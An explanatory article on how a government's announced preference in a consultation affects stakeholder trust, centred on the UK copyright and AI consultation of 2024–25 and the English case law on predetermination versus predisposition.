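# How announcing a preferred outcome affects trust in AI policy consultations

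## How governments consult on AI and how they reveal a preference

In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. In the consultation document, it said it preferred an opt-out copyright exception, which would let developers train AI on protected works unless the right holder objects. Most respondents rejected that option, and fifteen months later the government dropped its preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

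Governments often announce a preferred option when they consult. This could make the people affected by the eventual rule trust the government less, comply less readily, and doubt ministers who later say their minds are open. An announced preference can suggest that the decision has already been made. It can also be honest, and it gives respondents the government's actual reasons to argue with.

A consultation is a public body's formal invitation to comment on a question or proposal before the body decides. The invitation goes to stakeholders, the people or organisations that the decision would bind or protect. A copyright rule like the British one would bind AI developers and protect writers, musicians and publishers. A preferred option is the outcome that a government says it favours while the consultation is still open, and these two groups can interpret the same announcement in opposite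 ways.

Trust is the willingness to rely on a decision-maker whose conduct one cannot check. It depends on perceived competence, meaning whether the government seems to understand what it is regulating, and perceived integrity, meaning whether it seems honest about what it intends. A stakeholder can believe in one and doubt the other. In January 2026 Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, conceded to a House of Lords committee that the government had not fully understood the difficulties of an opt-out before it stated its preference, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' report *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’*. Her admission is a reason to doubt the government's competence. A suspicion that ministers had privately promised the outcome to technology companies would be a doubt about its integrity, which her admission neither confirms nor dispels.

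Compliance means doing what a rule requires, including cooperating with those who check. Cooperation matters a great deal with AI because a regulator who wants to know what data went into a model depends largely on the developer's records. A reassurance is a later statement that the government's mind is open or that a feared outcome will not happen. Ministers gave a mild reassurance in March 2026, when they wrote that the opt-out exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but they did not rule it out.

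### Forms of consultation

How much a consultation response can change a policy depends on when the government asks for it. The UK government's *Tax Consultation Framework* (2011), which it withdrew in September 2025, divided policy-making into five stages: setting objectives and identifying options, choosing the best option and designing it, drafting the legislation, implementing and monitoring the change, and reviewing it. The framework covered only tax, but its stages fit AI rules well enough, and the main forms of consultation happen at different stages.

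In a call for evidence, the first stage, officials ask for facts and experience without attaching a proposal. HMRC, the UK tax authority, ran one on the law of tax administration, and in *The tax administration framework* (2021) it promised to consult further on any resulting proposals. Respondents are freest at this stage, but they have less to comment on than they will later, since nobody can estimate the cost of a rule that does not yet exist.

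An options paper comes next, between the first and second stages, and sets out several courses of action with the arguments for each. The British copyright consultation was one, with four options that included leaving the law unchanged and letting developers mine any work without permission. Governments tend to reveal a preference at this point, because officials who have compared the options on paper have usually started to rank them.

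Consultation on a draft rule, the third stage, invites comment on legal text. Under the tax framework, the government had to publish most draft clauses at least three months before the bill and allow at least eight weeks for comment. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, found that 29 of its members systematically consult stakeholders at a late stage and only 7 do so early. In most member countries, then, a company or a union first gets a regular chance to comment after the government has written its preferred option into draft clauses, even if it does not label that option as preferred.

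The fourth form is a code that officials or independent experts draft with stakeholders, usually under a law that a parliament has already passed. The best-known AI example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent chairs wrote successive drafts, and developers, academics and civil-society groups commented on each. Participants in such a process can have a lot of influence over the details but none over the main question. In this case, the EU's AI Act had already fixed developers' duties, and the code only spelled out how they could meet them.

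Governments can use several forms of consultation in sequence. For its reform of the tax on share purchases, HMRC issued a call for evidence in 2020, set up a working group with industry in November 2021, and then consulted on proposals. Stakeholders who first see a preferred option at the end of such a sequence have had two earlier chances to shape it, whereas those who see it in the opening document have had no public chance to do so.

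### Five degrees of signalling

A government can reveal more or less of what it wants in any of these forms of consultation. The invented announcements below all concern whether someone other than the developer should test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before release, so they differ only in how strongly they signal a preference.

| Degree of signalling | Invented announcement | What a response can still change |
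|---|---|---|
| No option named | "Who, if anyone, should test frontier models before release? Send us evidence." | Whether the government acts at all |
| Several options, none favoured | "We could leave testing to developers, make them publish results, or give the job to a public institute. We have no favourite." | Which option wins |
| Tentative preferred option, with reasons | "We lean towards a public institute, because developers have little reason to publish bad results. Proof that small firms could not bear the delay would change our view." | Which option wins, if the response answers the reasons |
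| Decision in principle | "A public institute will test frontier models. Which models should it cover, and how long may it take?" | Scope, timing and detail |
| Decision already taken | "The testing rule starts on 1 March. Is our guidance clear?" | The guidance, and nothing in the rule |

The most important step is from a tentative preferred option to a decision in principle, although both name a single outcome and can be worded almost identically. *Consult Too Late and It Might Be Thrown Out*, a guide from the Consultation Institute, a British body that advises public authorities, offers a workable test, which is whether the authority can honestly say it could still choose option B over option A. English law draws roughly the same line. A public body may tell consultees which option it prefers, as the High Court restated in *JO, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Ealing* (2026),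 but it may not consult after predetermination, which means deciding so firmly that no response could change the outcome.

Documents do not always fit in one row. In the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), the British consultation paper, officials wrote that they had "not settled on the precise nature" of any intervention and invited views on every option. They also wrote that they would use responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach". The first passage describes a tentative preferred option, while the second reads much more like a decision in principle. A songwriter and an AI developer could both read the paper in good faith and disagree about what was still open.

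An exercise that only announces a final decision is not a consultation. Guidance from MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, calls the one-way communication of a regulatory decision "notification" and distinguishes it from consultation, in which information flows both ways. The Welsh Government advises officials who have already made a final decision to consider simply informing people of it. The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) tells departments, "Do not ask questions about issues on which you already have a final view".

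Not stating a preference also carries risks. In *The ‘minded to’ position*, the Consultation Institute argues that a transparent body states its provisional preference, along with its reasons and the alternatives it rejected, and that no authority needs to pretend it has no view. This is persuasive, because a ministry that privately leans towards one option but publishes three with "no favourite" misrepresents its position, and stakeholders can find out in other ways.

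### Indirect signals

People can learn a government's preference from what ministers say outside a consultation. Australia has been debating since 2025 whether to let AI companies train on local work, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech on AI policy in July 2026. In *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), the law firm Gilbert + Tobin took the government's announcements to mean that creators should keep control over how AI training uses their work. In the UK, a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office what guidance ministers receive on keeping, and appearing to keep, an open mind during consultations. The Cabinet Office replied that there is "no firm guidance on this matter" because each consultation is different (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

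A government can also seem to reveal a preference through how it handles a related bill during a consultation. While the British copyright consultation was open, Parliament was debating a data bill, and opponents of the opt-out exception tried to add protections for right holders to it. Those attempts failed. A government that resists such an amendment may only be waiting for the consultation responses, but to the people who wanted the protection, it looks as if the government has already decided.

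Investment announcements are harder to interpret because they come from companies. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reported in July that the AI developer Anthropic had linked that sum to clearer copyright law. In September, OpenAI made a change in the law a condition of even considering training models in Australia, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026). Two days later, The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) covered a further technology deal and the pressure on ministers to be cautious. Such a deal directly shows what the company wants. It becomes evidence about the government only when ministers welcome the money, and even then it is ambiguous, because Labor, the governing party, was divided on the question, as Stanciuc's *Australia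 AI copyright fight* (2026) reported.

The questions can give a preference away too. On the British online response form](https://)

In its *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the Intellectual Property Office first asked whether respondents agreed that the opt-out exception was most likely to meet the government's objectives, and only then asked which option they preferred. Governments can also reveal a preference by leaving options out. When ministers consulted in January 2026 on children's use of phones and social media, they offered a fixed set of mostly restrictive measures, and the Consultation Institute objected that the real work of developing options had happened before the public saw anything.

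Governments can also reveal a preference through leaked documents and through whom ministers meet. Australia's government ruled out a copyright exemption for AI companies in 2025. In 2026, leaked slides showed officials testing opt-outs, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Days after the leak, ministers met senior executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The MEAA, a union for journalists and performers, attacked the ministers for it in VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026).

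An indirect signal can outweigh the official text because the official text is so predictable. Consultation advisers supply model sentences saying that the authority has not yet decided, and a government has legal reasons to print one whether or not that is true. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender. Suppose a songwriter thinks it equally likely that ministers are open-minded and that they have decided, and that 99 in 100 open-minded governments print the disclaimer, as do 95 in 100 of those that have decided. After reading it, the songwriter should put the chance of an open mind at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%, up from 50%. Now suppose ministers reject a protective amendment, which 40 in 100 open-minded governments would do and 80 in 100 of the others. Starting again from even odds, the chance of an open mind falls to 0.40 / (0.40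 + 0.80), or about 33%. The figures are made up, but in general a signal is informative to the extent that the two kinds of government would behave differently.

A stronger signal of the government's preference is not necessarily more accurate. Officials test options that ministers later drop, and a department that consults properly has to meet the companies it would regulate. Stakeholders may see a slide deck and infer that a decision has been made when it has not. Their trust depends on what they infer, even if it is wrong.

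### The claim in three links

Organisations that promote consultation tend to assume it is beneficial. The OECD says continuous engagement can help boost trust in government, and the Consultation Institute warns that confidence collapses when stakeholders think they are taking part in a tick-box exercise. Both are assertions by interested parties, and neither isolates the effect of announcing a preference. The claim that an early announcement does damage depends on three linked claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

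1. An early signal lowers trust. Stakeholders who learn which outcome the government prefers, from the official text or from indirect signals, come to doubt that their responses count. The rival explanation is that they dislike the outcome and would have been just as angry to hear of it at the end.
2. Lower trust weakens compliance. People who think the process was a sham obey the rule grudgingly, or withhold the cooperation on which checking depends. This can only hold for those of whom the rule asks something, and the group that loses trust may be a different one. In the copyright dispute the creators were the aggrieved party, while most of the duties would have fallen on developers. Creators would still have had to reserve their rights and negotiate licences. A House of Lords committee did conclude in 2026 that trust had suffered and licensing had stalled, by Hogan Lovells' account, but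 it blamed prolonged uncertainty and a drawn-out consultation, which is a different cause from an early preference.
3. Lower trust makes later reassurances less believable. Once stakeholders suspect that ministers had decided, a statement that minds are open sounds like one more model sentence, and the government may have to give up something of value, such as the preferred option itself, before anyone believes it.

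## The UK copyright and AI consultation of 2024–25

AI developers copy enormous numbers of songs, novels, photographs and other copyrighted works to train their models, often by collecting them from the open web without asking anyone. Right holders say this infringes UK copyright. Some developers reply that existing exceptions cover it, such as the one for temporary copies that a computer makes while processing something. Others say that they train abroad, where UK copyright law does not apply. The courts have settled little. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy when someone brings it into the UK, but it found no evidence that Stability AI's model contained copies of the works. The case was still under appeal when the UK government reported on it in March 2026.

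### The exception that ministers withdrew

The consultation that opened in December 2024 was the second attempt to settle this. An earlier government had consulted from 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022 on several questions about AI and intellectual property. One concerned text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which includes AI training. UK law already allowed mining for non-commercial research. In the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, the paper for that consultation, officials offered five courses:

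- leave the law alone
- encourage better licensing
- extend the research exception to commercial research and to databases
- allow mining for any purpose unless the right holder opts out
- allow mining for any purpose with no opt-out

They marked none of the five options as preferred and asked respondents to rank them, but warned that the last would be "the least favourable to rights holders".

The government still had a general pro-technology leaning. The consultation paper opened with the government's ambition to be "the most pro-tech Government ever", and Hogan Lovells' *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property* observed that ministers had signalled from the outset how central AI innovation was to their plans.

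The UK government received 88 written submissions, according to *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, the page on which it announced the outcome. George Freeman, the science minister who later had to explain the episode to MPs, recalled that right holders had argued for no change. Technology firms wanted a looser law, as did researchers in the life and social sciences, who said they often could not find the person whose permission they needed to use material on the internet.

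On 28 June 2022 the government chose the exception with no opt-out, which Bird & Bird's *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial text and data mining* identified as the most permissive option on the list. Anyone with lawful access to a work could have mined it for any purpose. Publishers could still have charged for access, for instance through subscriptions, but could not have refused the mining.

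The plan lasted seven months. In January 2023 a House of Lords committee called the proposals "misguided" and asked for an immediate pause (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and the creative industries*). On 1 February Freeman told MPs that the proposals "were not correct" and would not go ahead. He said officials should have picked up the strength of feeling before the announcement, and he partly blamed the previous summer's political turmoil for what went wrong. When an MP asked whether this was now government policy, he admitted that other ministers still had to clear it. In *Copyright*, a written parliamentary answer of 2 May, Freeman (2023) confirmed the withdrawal and promised a code of practice by the summer, written with help from developers and right holders.

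A musician or publisher could reasonably have concluded that an options paper with no stated favourite offered no protection, since ministers had gone on to pick the option that their officials had described as worst for right holders. They could also have concluded that loud opposition after an announcement worked better than a careful submission before it. UK Music, the industry's trade body, took some pride in the result. In its *Cross-Party MPs Support Against Copyright Exception Leads To Key Ministerial Announcement* (2023), its chief executive said that the whole industry had been united against the plan. How much this history affected the responses in 2025 can only be inferred, but UK Music, at least, opposed the government's proposals both times.

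### The December 2024 paper

A Labour government took office in 2024 and reopened the question. Its consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government set three objectives in the consultation paper. Right holders should be able to control the use of their work and get paid for it. Developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of online content. The law should be clear, with developers more open about what they train on. The government then compared four options against these objectives.

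| Option | Rule | Officials' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | Prolongs the uncertainty for both sides |
| 1 | Developers need a licence for every protected work they train on | Gives right holders more control, but deters investment, and some leading models might not reach the UK |
| 2 | Developers may mine protected works without permission, with few or no restrictions | Helps developers, but right holders lose control and payment |
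| 3 | Developers may mine works to which they have lawful access unless the right holder has reserved them, and must be open about their sources | Appears able to meet all three objectives |

The case for option 3, the opt-out exception, was roughly that developers would no longer risk a lawsuit for training on ordinary web pages, so more of them might train in the UK. A right holder who reserved a work would have a clear claim against anyone who used it without permission, and so could sell licences. Officials gave the example of a news publisher that reserves all its articles and then negotiates licences, while developers use less valuable material free of charge. If developers disclosed their sources, the publisher could see who had used which articles. The European Union already had a similar rule, so many firms knew how to work with one.

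Many right holders did not see this as a compromise. They believed that the law already gave them the right to refuse, and that they lacked a way to find out who was copying their work and to stop it. Option 3 offered them help with enforcement, but in exchange it would treat silence as consent.

Officials called the opt-out exception (option 3) "the primary object of this consultation" and titled the next chapter, which detailed it, "Our proposed approach". They stated their preference most plainly in an annex, the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Summary assessment of options*, where they called the exception "our preferred option for this consultation". It was the only option to get a full scorecard there. Officials rated its overall effect as positive, although they could not yet put a monetary value on any of its costs or benefits.

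Officials welcomed further views on option 0, which would leave the law unchanged, in the main paper, but wrote in the annex that the government "has rejected this option, but will seek views on it during consultation". Someone who supported that option and read the annex would have learned that ministers had ruled it out before asking for views.

Elsewhere in the same paper, officials signalled a preference more carefully. UK law gives copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author, and officials asked whether this should continue. They were "minded to reject" keeping the rule as it stood. They preferred to remove it if the consultation produced too little evidence of its benefits, but took no definitive view because the technology had changed so much since they last asked. Respondents therefore knew what kind of evidence would matter. Most people who answered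 supported removal, and in 2026 the government still proposed it. This was an easier question, since few people stood to lose much.

### The missing opt-out tool

The opt-out exception depended on a tool that did not yet exist in usable form. Right holders would need a simple way to opt a work out that every developer's software would recognise. The most common method is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers may visit. More than half of news publishers already used it to block the main AI crawlers. But it applies to a whole site rather than a single work, and it cannot allow a search engine to index a page while forbidding the page's use in AI training. A photographer whose picture appears on a magazine's website does not control that site's file.

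The alternatives were no more mature. Right holders could attach a notice to the work itself, but developers did not consistently adopt the standards for these notices. They could also join a registry, such as the "Do Not Train" list run by the company Spawning, but no law obliged developers to consult one. Officials acknowledged that existing tools had "significant technical limitations" and promised not to introduce the exception without effective tools and rules on openness.

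They also left open how much developers would have to disclose, what developers should do about an unmarked copy of a work whose owner had reserved the rights elsewhere, and how to treat models trained abroad. They did not know whether the European version had led to more licensing.

So respondents had to judge option 3 by guessing how the tool would turn out. In its March 2026 report, the government described two possibilities. If opting out was easy and many right holders did it, developers would still need licences for most of what they wanted, and little would change. If it was difficult, most works would stay available, and the result would be much like option 2. Officials could not say which was more likely. Creators feared the second outcome and several large developers feared the first, so the proposed compromise had opponents on both sides.

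### The responses

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. It published the first results in its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Among online respondents, 88% chose option 1, 7% option 0, 3% option 3 and 0.5% option 2, while 1.5% indicated no preference. When officials later added the preferences they could identify in the emails, the shares were 81% for option 1, 10% for option 0 and 3% for option 3.

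Neither option 0 nor option 1 would give developers a new copyright exception, and together they drew 95% of the online vote. Many supporters of option 1 told the government that they were content with the existing law and mainly wanted developers to disclose their sources so that right holders could enforce it.

Anyone could respond to the consultation, and the people with most to lose had the strongest reason to, so these figures can't be read like a poll of a representative sample. A novelist who expects a model to imitate her books is more likely to fill in a long form than a hospital that might one day buy a diagnostic tool trained on journal articles. Most responses came from right holders and the creative industries, many of them from individuals. The government acknowledged that the AI users who responded may not have reflected the full variety of sectors.

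More than 3,000 responses followed template letters or template survey answers circulated by interested organisations, and officials recorded each one separately. The 88% therefore partly measures how well those organisations mobilised their members, though people who sent templates may have sincerely agreed with them. It cannot show what the public, or even the average musician, thinks.

For policy-making, the arguments in consultation responses matter more than the response totals. After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without using AI, and about 80 officials worked through them.

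Most technology firms favoured option 3 or option 2. Google supported a modified version of the opt-out exception, alongside a separate exception for research. The trade body techUK said some of its members regarded option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to stay competitive. The IP Federation, which speaks for companies that own a lot of intellectual property, wanted the government to enact option 3 "without delay". Outside industry, Keller (2025) argued for the Open Future Foundation, in *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that option 3 was the most likely to meet the objectives because the European approach struck a sensible balance.

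Other developers wanted more than the government was offering. Anthropic argued that option 2 would give legal certainty and help with AI safety and reducing bias. OpenAI said the flexible "fair use" defence in American law had made its investments in the United States possible. It also worried that an opt-out would require checking for newly reserved works with each new training run, "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, also backed option 2, arguing that the other options would favour the technology giants over start-ups.

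### The campaign and the data bill

The creative industries also made their case outside the consultation form. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile right holders against any change that would let developers train on their work without permission. The template responses spread the same arguments among people with no lawyer or trade body. Many individuals used one to warn that small creators were "the least likely to reserve their rights" and would suffer most from competition with AI models.

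Opponents could also press their case in Parliament through the Data (Use and Access) Bill. In January 2025 the House of Lords amended it to put copyright obligations on AI companies. The Commons debated the bill on 12 February, less than two weeks before the consultation closed, and some MPs urged ministers to keep the amendments (Complete Music Update, *MPs urge government to maintain AI and copyright amendments in Data Bill*, 2025).

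The amendments meant that ministers could also complain about timing, because Parliament was trying to settle part of the question before the consultation had closed.

The two Houses passed the bill back and forth in a long dispute over copyright, which Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* calls "Parliamentary ping-pong". The compromise that ended it imposed duties on the government but none on AI companies. Section 135 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish an economic assessment of all four options, covering the effects on right holders and developers, including individuals and small firms.

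Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, covering systems developed abroad as well as in the UK. The report had to consider each option and make proposals on technical tools, access to data, disclosure by developers, licensing and enforcement. Both documents were due by 18 March 2026. Section 137 also required an interim statement, which the government published on 15 December 2025.

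The campaigners got a reporting requirement instead of the protection they wanted, but the requirement had some value. In the 2024 annex, officials had scored only the option they preferred. The law now required them to examine all four, including the one they had described as rejected. In the report, published on 18 March 2026, the government dropped its preference and said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that a change would meet its objectives. This left the law unchanged for the time being, as option 0 would have done.

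### Objections to the policy and to the process

Respondents had several distinct complaints about option 3 itself, which would have applied equally if ministers had announced it without consulting.

- **Principle.** UK Music told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". The National Union of Journalists took the same line and, according to InPublishing, proposed an opt-in that a journalist could later revoke.
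- **Burden.** The Motion Picture Association objected that right holders would have to protect themselves, and that not all of them could afford to. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that for individuals with a large body of work, opting out would be "impossible".
- **Legality.** The British Copyright Council argued that the exception would breach the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty under which exceptions must be confined to special cases and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.
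- **Effect.** Sony Music Entertainment said that without a working opt-out, option 3 was the same as option 2.

Objections to the process are harder to find in respondents' own words. The clearest came from the Society of Authors, which said the options and the consultation documents "are actually creating uncertainty" and that this was already hurting the market for licences. A developer who expects free access next year has less reason to pay for a licence now, whether or not ministers have made up their minds.

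Some respondents disputed how officials had presented the choices. They said the paper wrongly described other countries' exceptions as broad, because Japan's, for example, does not cover uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Others proposed options the paper had left out, most often an exception limited to purposes such as scientific research.

The complaint that the government had made up its mind too soon appears mainly in press coverage. Complete Music Update (2025) traced the backlash to the government's support for an exception "even before completing its big consultation". It also quoted Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from the developer Stability AI over its use of copyright works, as saying that ministers "should listen to the people" and rule out an exception immediately. His demand combined objections to the process and the policy, because it treated adopting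 the majority's answer as proof that ministers had listened. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) quotes Ellie Peers of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, who spoke only about the policy: "UK copyright needs to be enforced not weakened."

Ministers later accepted part of the complaint about the process, acknowledging that stating a preference had been a mistake (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright*, 2026).

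Few of the published responses complain about the process, but this is weak evidence that respondents did not mind ministers announcing a preference. The survey asked which option they preferred and how an exception should work, but not whether they thought ministers were listening. The government also chose which responses to quote in its report. In the quoted responses, OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted a different outcome from the one ministers had announced, argued about cost, investment and legal certainty, much as the creators argued about consent and lost income.

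## The difference between having a preference and having decided

Ministers came to regard their stated preference for an opt-out exception as a mistake, but English law did not stop them from stating it. Judges distinguish predetermination from predisposition, which means leaning towards an outcome while remaining willing to change course. A predisposed public body may consult, but if it has already decided, a court can declare the consultation unlawful and may quash the decision that follows.

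Because the two can look identical on paper, judges have had to work out how to tell them apart from outside.

### The four requirements

In 1985 a High Court judge quashed a decision by Brent, a London borough, to close two schools, because the council had not consulted parents lawfully. He adopted four requirements that the barrister Stephen Sedley had put to him. Lawyers now call them the Gunning requirements, after the name of the case. Lord Wilson (2014), in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey*, endorsed them in the Supreme Court:

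1. The public body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for a proposal that people can consider it and respond intelligently.
3. It allows them adequate time to do so.
4. It conscientiously takes their responses into account when it decides.

Under the first and fourth requirements, the body must keep an open mind. It must still be able to change its proposal when the consultation opens, and it must actually weigh the responses when it decides. A body that fails the first requirement can hardly meet the fourth, because responses cannot influence a decision it has already made.

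How officials act after a consultation is also evidence of whether they had already decided before it began. The barrister Clive Sheldon, in *Consultation and Legitimate Expectations*, called the first requirement "a proxy for whether the decision-maker has made up its mind". He wrote that an authority that does not properly consider the responses lays itself open to the charge that it had already made up its mind. A council that rewrites its plan after reading the responses has a good answer to that charge, although changing the details proves little about whether the main point was ever open.

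### Disclosing the rejected options

A public body may put forward one favoured option, and several leading cases concern how much it must tell people about the others. In the 1980s, Gateshead, in north-east England, had too few children to keep viable sixth forms in all its secondary schools. The council consulted, and then decided to set up sixth-form colleges instead. In *Nichol v Gateshead Metropolitan Borough Council* (1988), the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge from local parents because the council had made clear what the other options were.

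Brent was in court again in 2011, this time over libraries. Its officers had identified a preferred plan that involved closing six of them, and its executive approved the plan for consultation in November 2010. After three months of public consultation, the council made its decision in April 2011. Residents claimed that it had closed its mind to other ways of meeting its duties, according to the High Court judgment published by the National Archives. Mr Justice Ouseley disagreed. In the passage that Sheldon quotes, he saw "no conflict" between keeping an open mind and consulting on a preferred route, since nothing suggested that Brent would have refused to reconsider if someone had made a strong enough case. He also found that Brent did not have to consult on every alternative, because he thought that would make consultation far too slow and complex. The residents appealed on other grounds,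 including equality law, and lost again, as Local Government Lawyer's *Brent defeats Court of Appeal challenge to library cuts* reported.

The Supreme Court set a limit on this freedom in the Haringey case. In 2012 central government told councils to design their own schemes for reducing poorer households' council tax, and cut the funding. Haringey, another London borough, proposed to pass the cut on to claimants, who would lose about £1 in every £5 of their support. It delivered consultation papers to 36,000 households. Officials presented the loss as a direct result of the government's cut, and did not mention that the council could have raised council tax, reduced services or drawn on reserves of £76.8 million.

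Lord Wilson held that fairness required a brief reference to these alternatives and to the council's reasons for rejecting them. Lord Reed reached the same result based on the purpose of this particular legal duty, which he thought was public participation. In his view, ordinary residents could not express an intelligent view without some idea of how else the council might find the money.

The responses suggest that the omission mattered. Of the 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails Haringey received, at least ten suggested cutting services and at least eleven suggested raising council tax. The responses did have some influence, because the council exempted disabled people from the cut afterwards, but the court still declared the consultation unlawful. A public body can therefore be open to changing details and still mislead people about what else was possible. The court did not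 order a new consultation because the scheme had been running for well over a year by then.

Birmingham had proposed a similar cut and told its residents that it could avoid one by raising council tax by about 4.4%, reducing services, or doing some of each. It then asked which they would choose. Lord Wilson called this presentation fair, and it took only a few sentences. But in a 2015 case against Trafford council, described in Local Government Lawyer's *Local Government Reorganisation 2026*, the judge stressed that Lord Wilson had required disclosure of discarded options only "sometimes". The UK copyright paper disclosed far more than Haringey had, describing four options and officials' objections to each.

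### Proposing too little

Greenpeace won a case in 2007 for nearly the opposite reason. In 2003 the UK government had promised "the fullest public consultation" before it changed its policy of not supporting new nuclear power stations. Thornton and Edwards explain in *Power hungry* that the consultation paper contained no proposals as such and gave no information of substance on the two critical issues, cost and nuclear waste. A committee studying the waste problem published its draft report two weeks after the consultation closed, according to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007).

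Mr Justice Sullivan thought the document looked like an issues paper, which officials publish before they have definite proposals to consult on. He ruled that the process had gone "clearly and radically wrong", a high threshold that later judges have often repeated. He declared the decision to support new stations unlawful but declined to quash it, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*. The trade secretary, Alistair Darling, accepted the ruling and said the government would consult again, World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* reported. In January 2008, after the second consultation, the government again backed new nuclear stations.

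The ruling is evidence that a neutral paper is not always fairer. The consultation was unfair partly because the government had named no proposal for people to attack.

### How a judge looks for a closed mind

The most detailed recent ruling on a stated preference concerns school inspections in England. The government had abandoned one-word school grades after the death of a headteacher, Ruth Perry. A coroner found that an inspection had contributed to her death. In February 2025 Ofsted, the inspectorate, proposed a five-point scale in a consultation, explained why it thought five alternatives were weaker, and asked for other ideas. The National Association of Head Teachers (NAHT), a union, wanted written reports with no grades, and went to court four days after the consultation closed. Its general secretary gave evidence that Ofsted had told the union beforehand that having no grades "was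 not an option they would be prepared to consider".

In *NAHT v Ofsted* (2025), Mr Justice Saini refused permission for a full hearing. He reasoned that a public body needs at least a tentative view, or respondents will have nothing to focus on. It may therefore consult on a preferred option, but it crosses a "red line" if it has closed its mind to any changes. The question for the court was whether the process was "so unfair as to be unlawful".

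He found no arguable case that Ofsted had crossed the line, and gave several reasons:

- Ofsted had written throughout of proposals, and had invited comments on other scales and on new ideas. It had added those questions at the unions' request.
- The union had used them to argue for reports without grades, so it had evidently understood that it could.
- Only the chief inspector could take the decision, and nothing suggested that he already had. The union had not identified who at Ofsted had ruled its option out.
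- Ofsted had postponed its response from July to September to give officials time to consider more than 6,500 replies, which would make little sense if it had already decided.

The two-month delay is the most persuasive of these, because it required a real sacrifice, while asking an open question did not. After the consultation, Ofsted also renamed the grades and reduced the number of areas inspectors would assess, but it kept the five-point scale.

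The judge gave more weight to published documents than to the union's account of what Ofsted had said in private. Sheldon had warned that a junior official's remark that the decision is already made will not usually persuade a court, but the same remark from the decision-maker might. He advised decision-makers to talk in public about what will happen "if" a plan goes ahead, and to avoid acts that make sense only after a decision, such as sending dismissal notices to staff while still consulting on whether to close their building. This is sound legal advice, but it also means that courts rely largely on evidence from people who know what a court will look for.

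### When the duties apply

English public bodies have no general duty to consult. They must do so if a statute requires it, if they have promised to consult or have an established practice of consulting, or, exceptionally, if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. A body that consults voluntarily must still do it properly. In 2025 the Court of Appeal narrowed what counts as consulting in *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State*.

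The case began in December 2022, when the Home Office discussed a new definition of "serious disruption" by protesters with police leaders and sent them draft clauses. It did not seek the views of any group that represented protesters. Liberty, a campaign group, argued that this was a one-sided consultation and therefore unlawful, and the High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding but still struck down the regulations, because "more than minor" disruption could not count as "serious". It held that whether an exchange is a formal consultation depends on its purpose and character. The Home Office had wanted operational advice from the police and had not set out to hear arguments from all sides.

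Part of this reasoning applied only to the police, who are an arm of the state. But the judges also approved an older ruling on a case where ministers had talked to insurers, but not to the solicitors on the other side, before cutting legal fees. In that case Lord Justice Elias said that a government's failure to listen to some groups was a matter "for the ballot box". So a minister could probably discuss a draft AI rule with developers alone, with no legal duty to hear from musicians, as long as nobody had opened a formal consultation.

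A second limit is that the plan must be definite enough. The Court of Appeal referred to a 2023 ruling about a government survey of disabled people, which ministers had used to prepare a general strategy. The Gunning requirements did not apply to the survey because officials were not proposing a specific decision. The requirements apply only if a proposal is open enough for responses to influence it and definite enough for officials to explain it. Respondents to a broad call for evidence may therefore have fewer legal rights than those responding to a stated preference. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Another twist in the consultation case law* notes that most consultations are clearly labelled as such, and that the 2025 ruling does not weaken the duties attached to them.

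### The American and European standards

In the United States, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish its proposal, or at least describe the subject, and take comments, so the process normally starts with a public preference. In *Association of National Advertisers v FTC* (1979), advertisers tried to remove the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission from a rulemaking on television advertising to children because he had already spoken in favour of restrictions. A federal appeals court let him stay, holding that an official should be disqualified only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome.

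English judges sometimes use a test that sounds easier to meet. In a 2024 case about the West Midlands police, the question was whether there was "a real possibility of predetermination", according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW. The difference between the tests may matter less than it seems, given how readily the NAHT claim failed.

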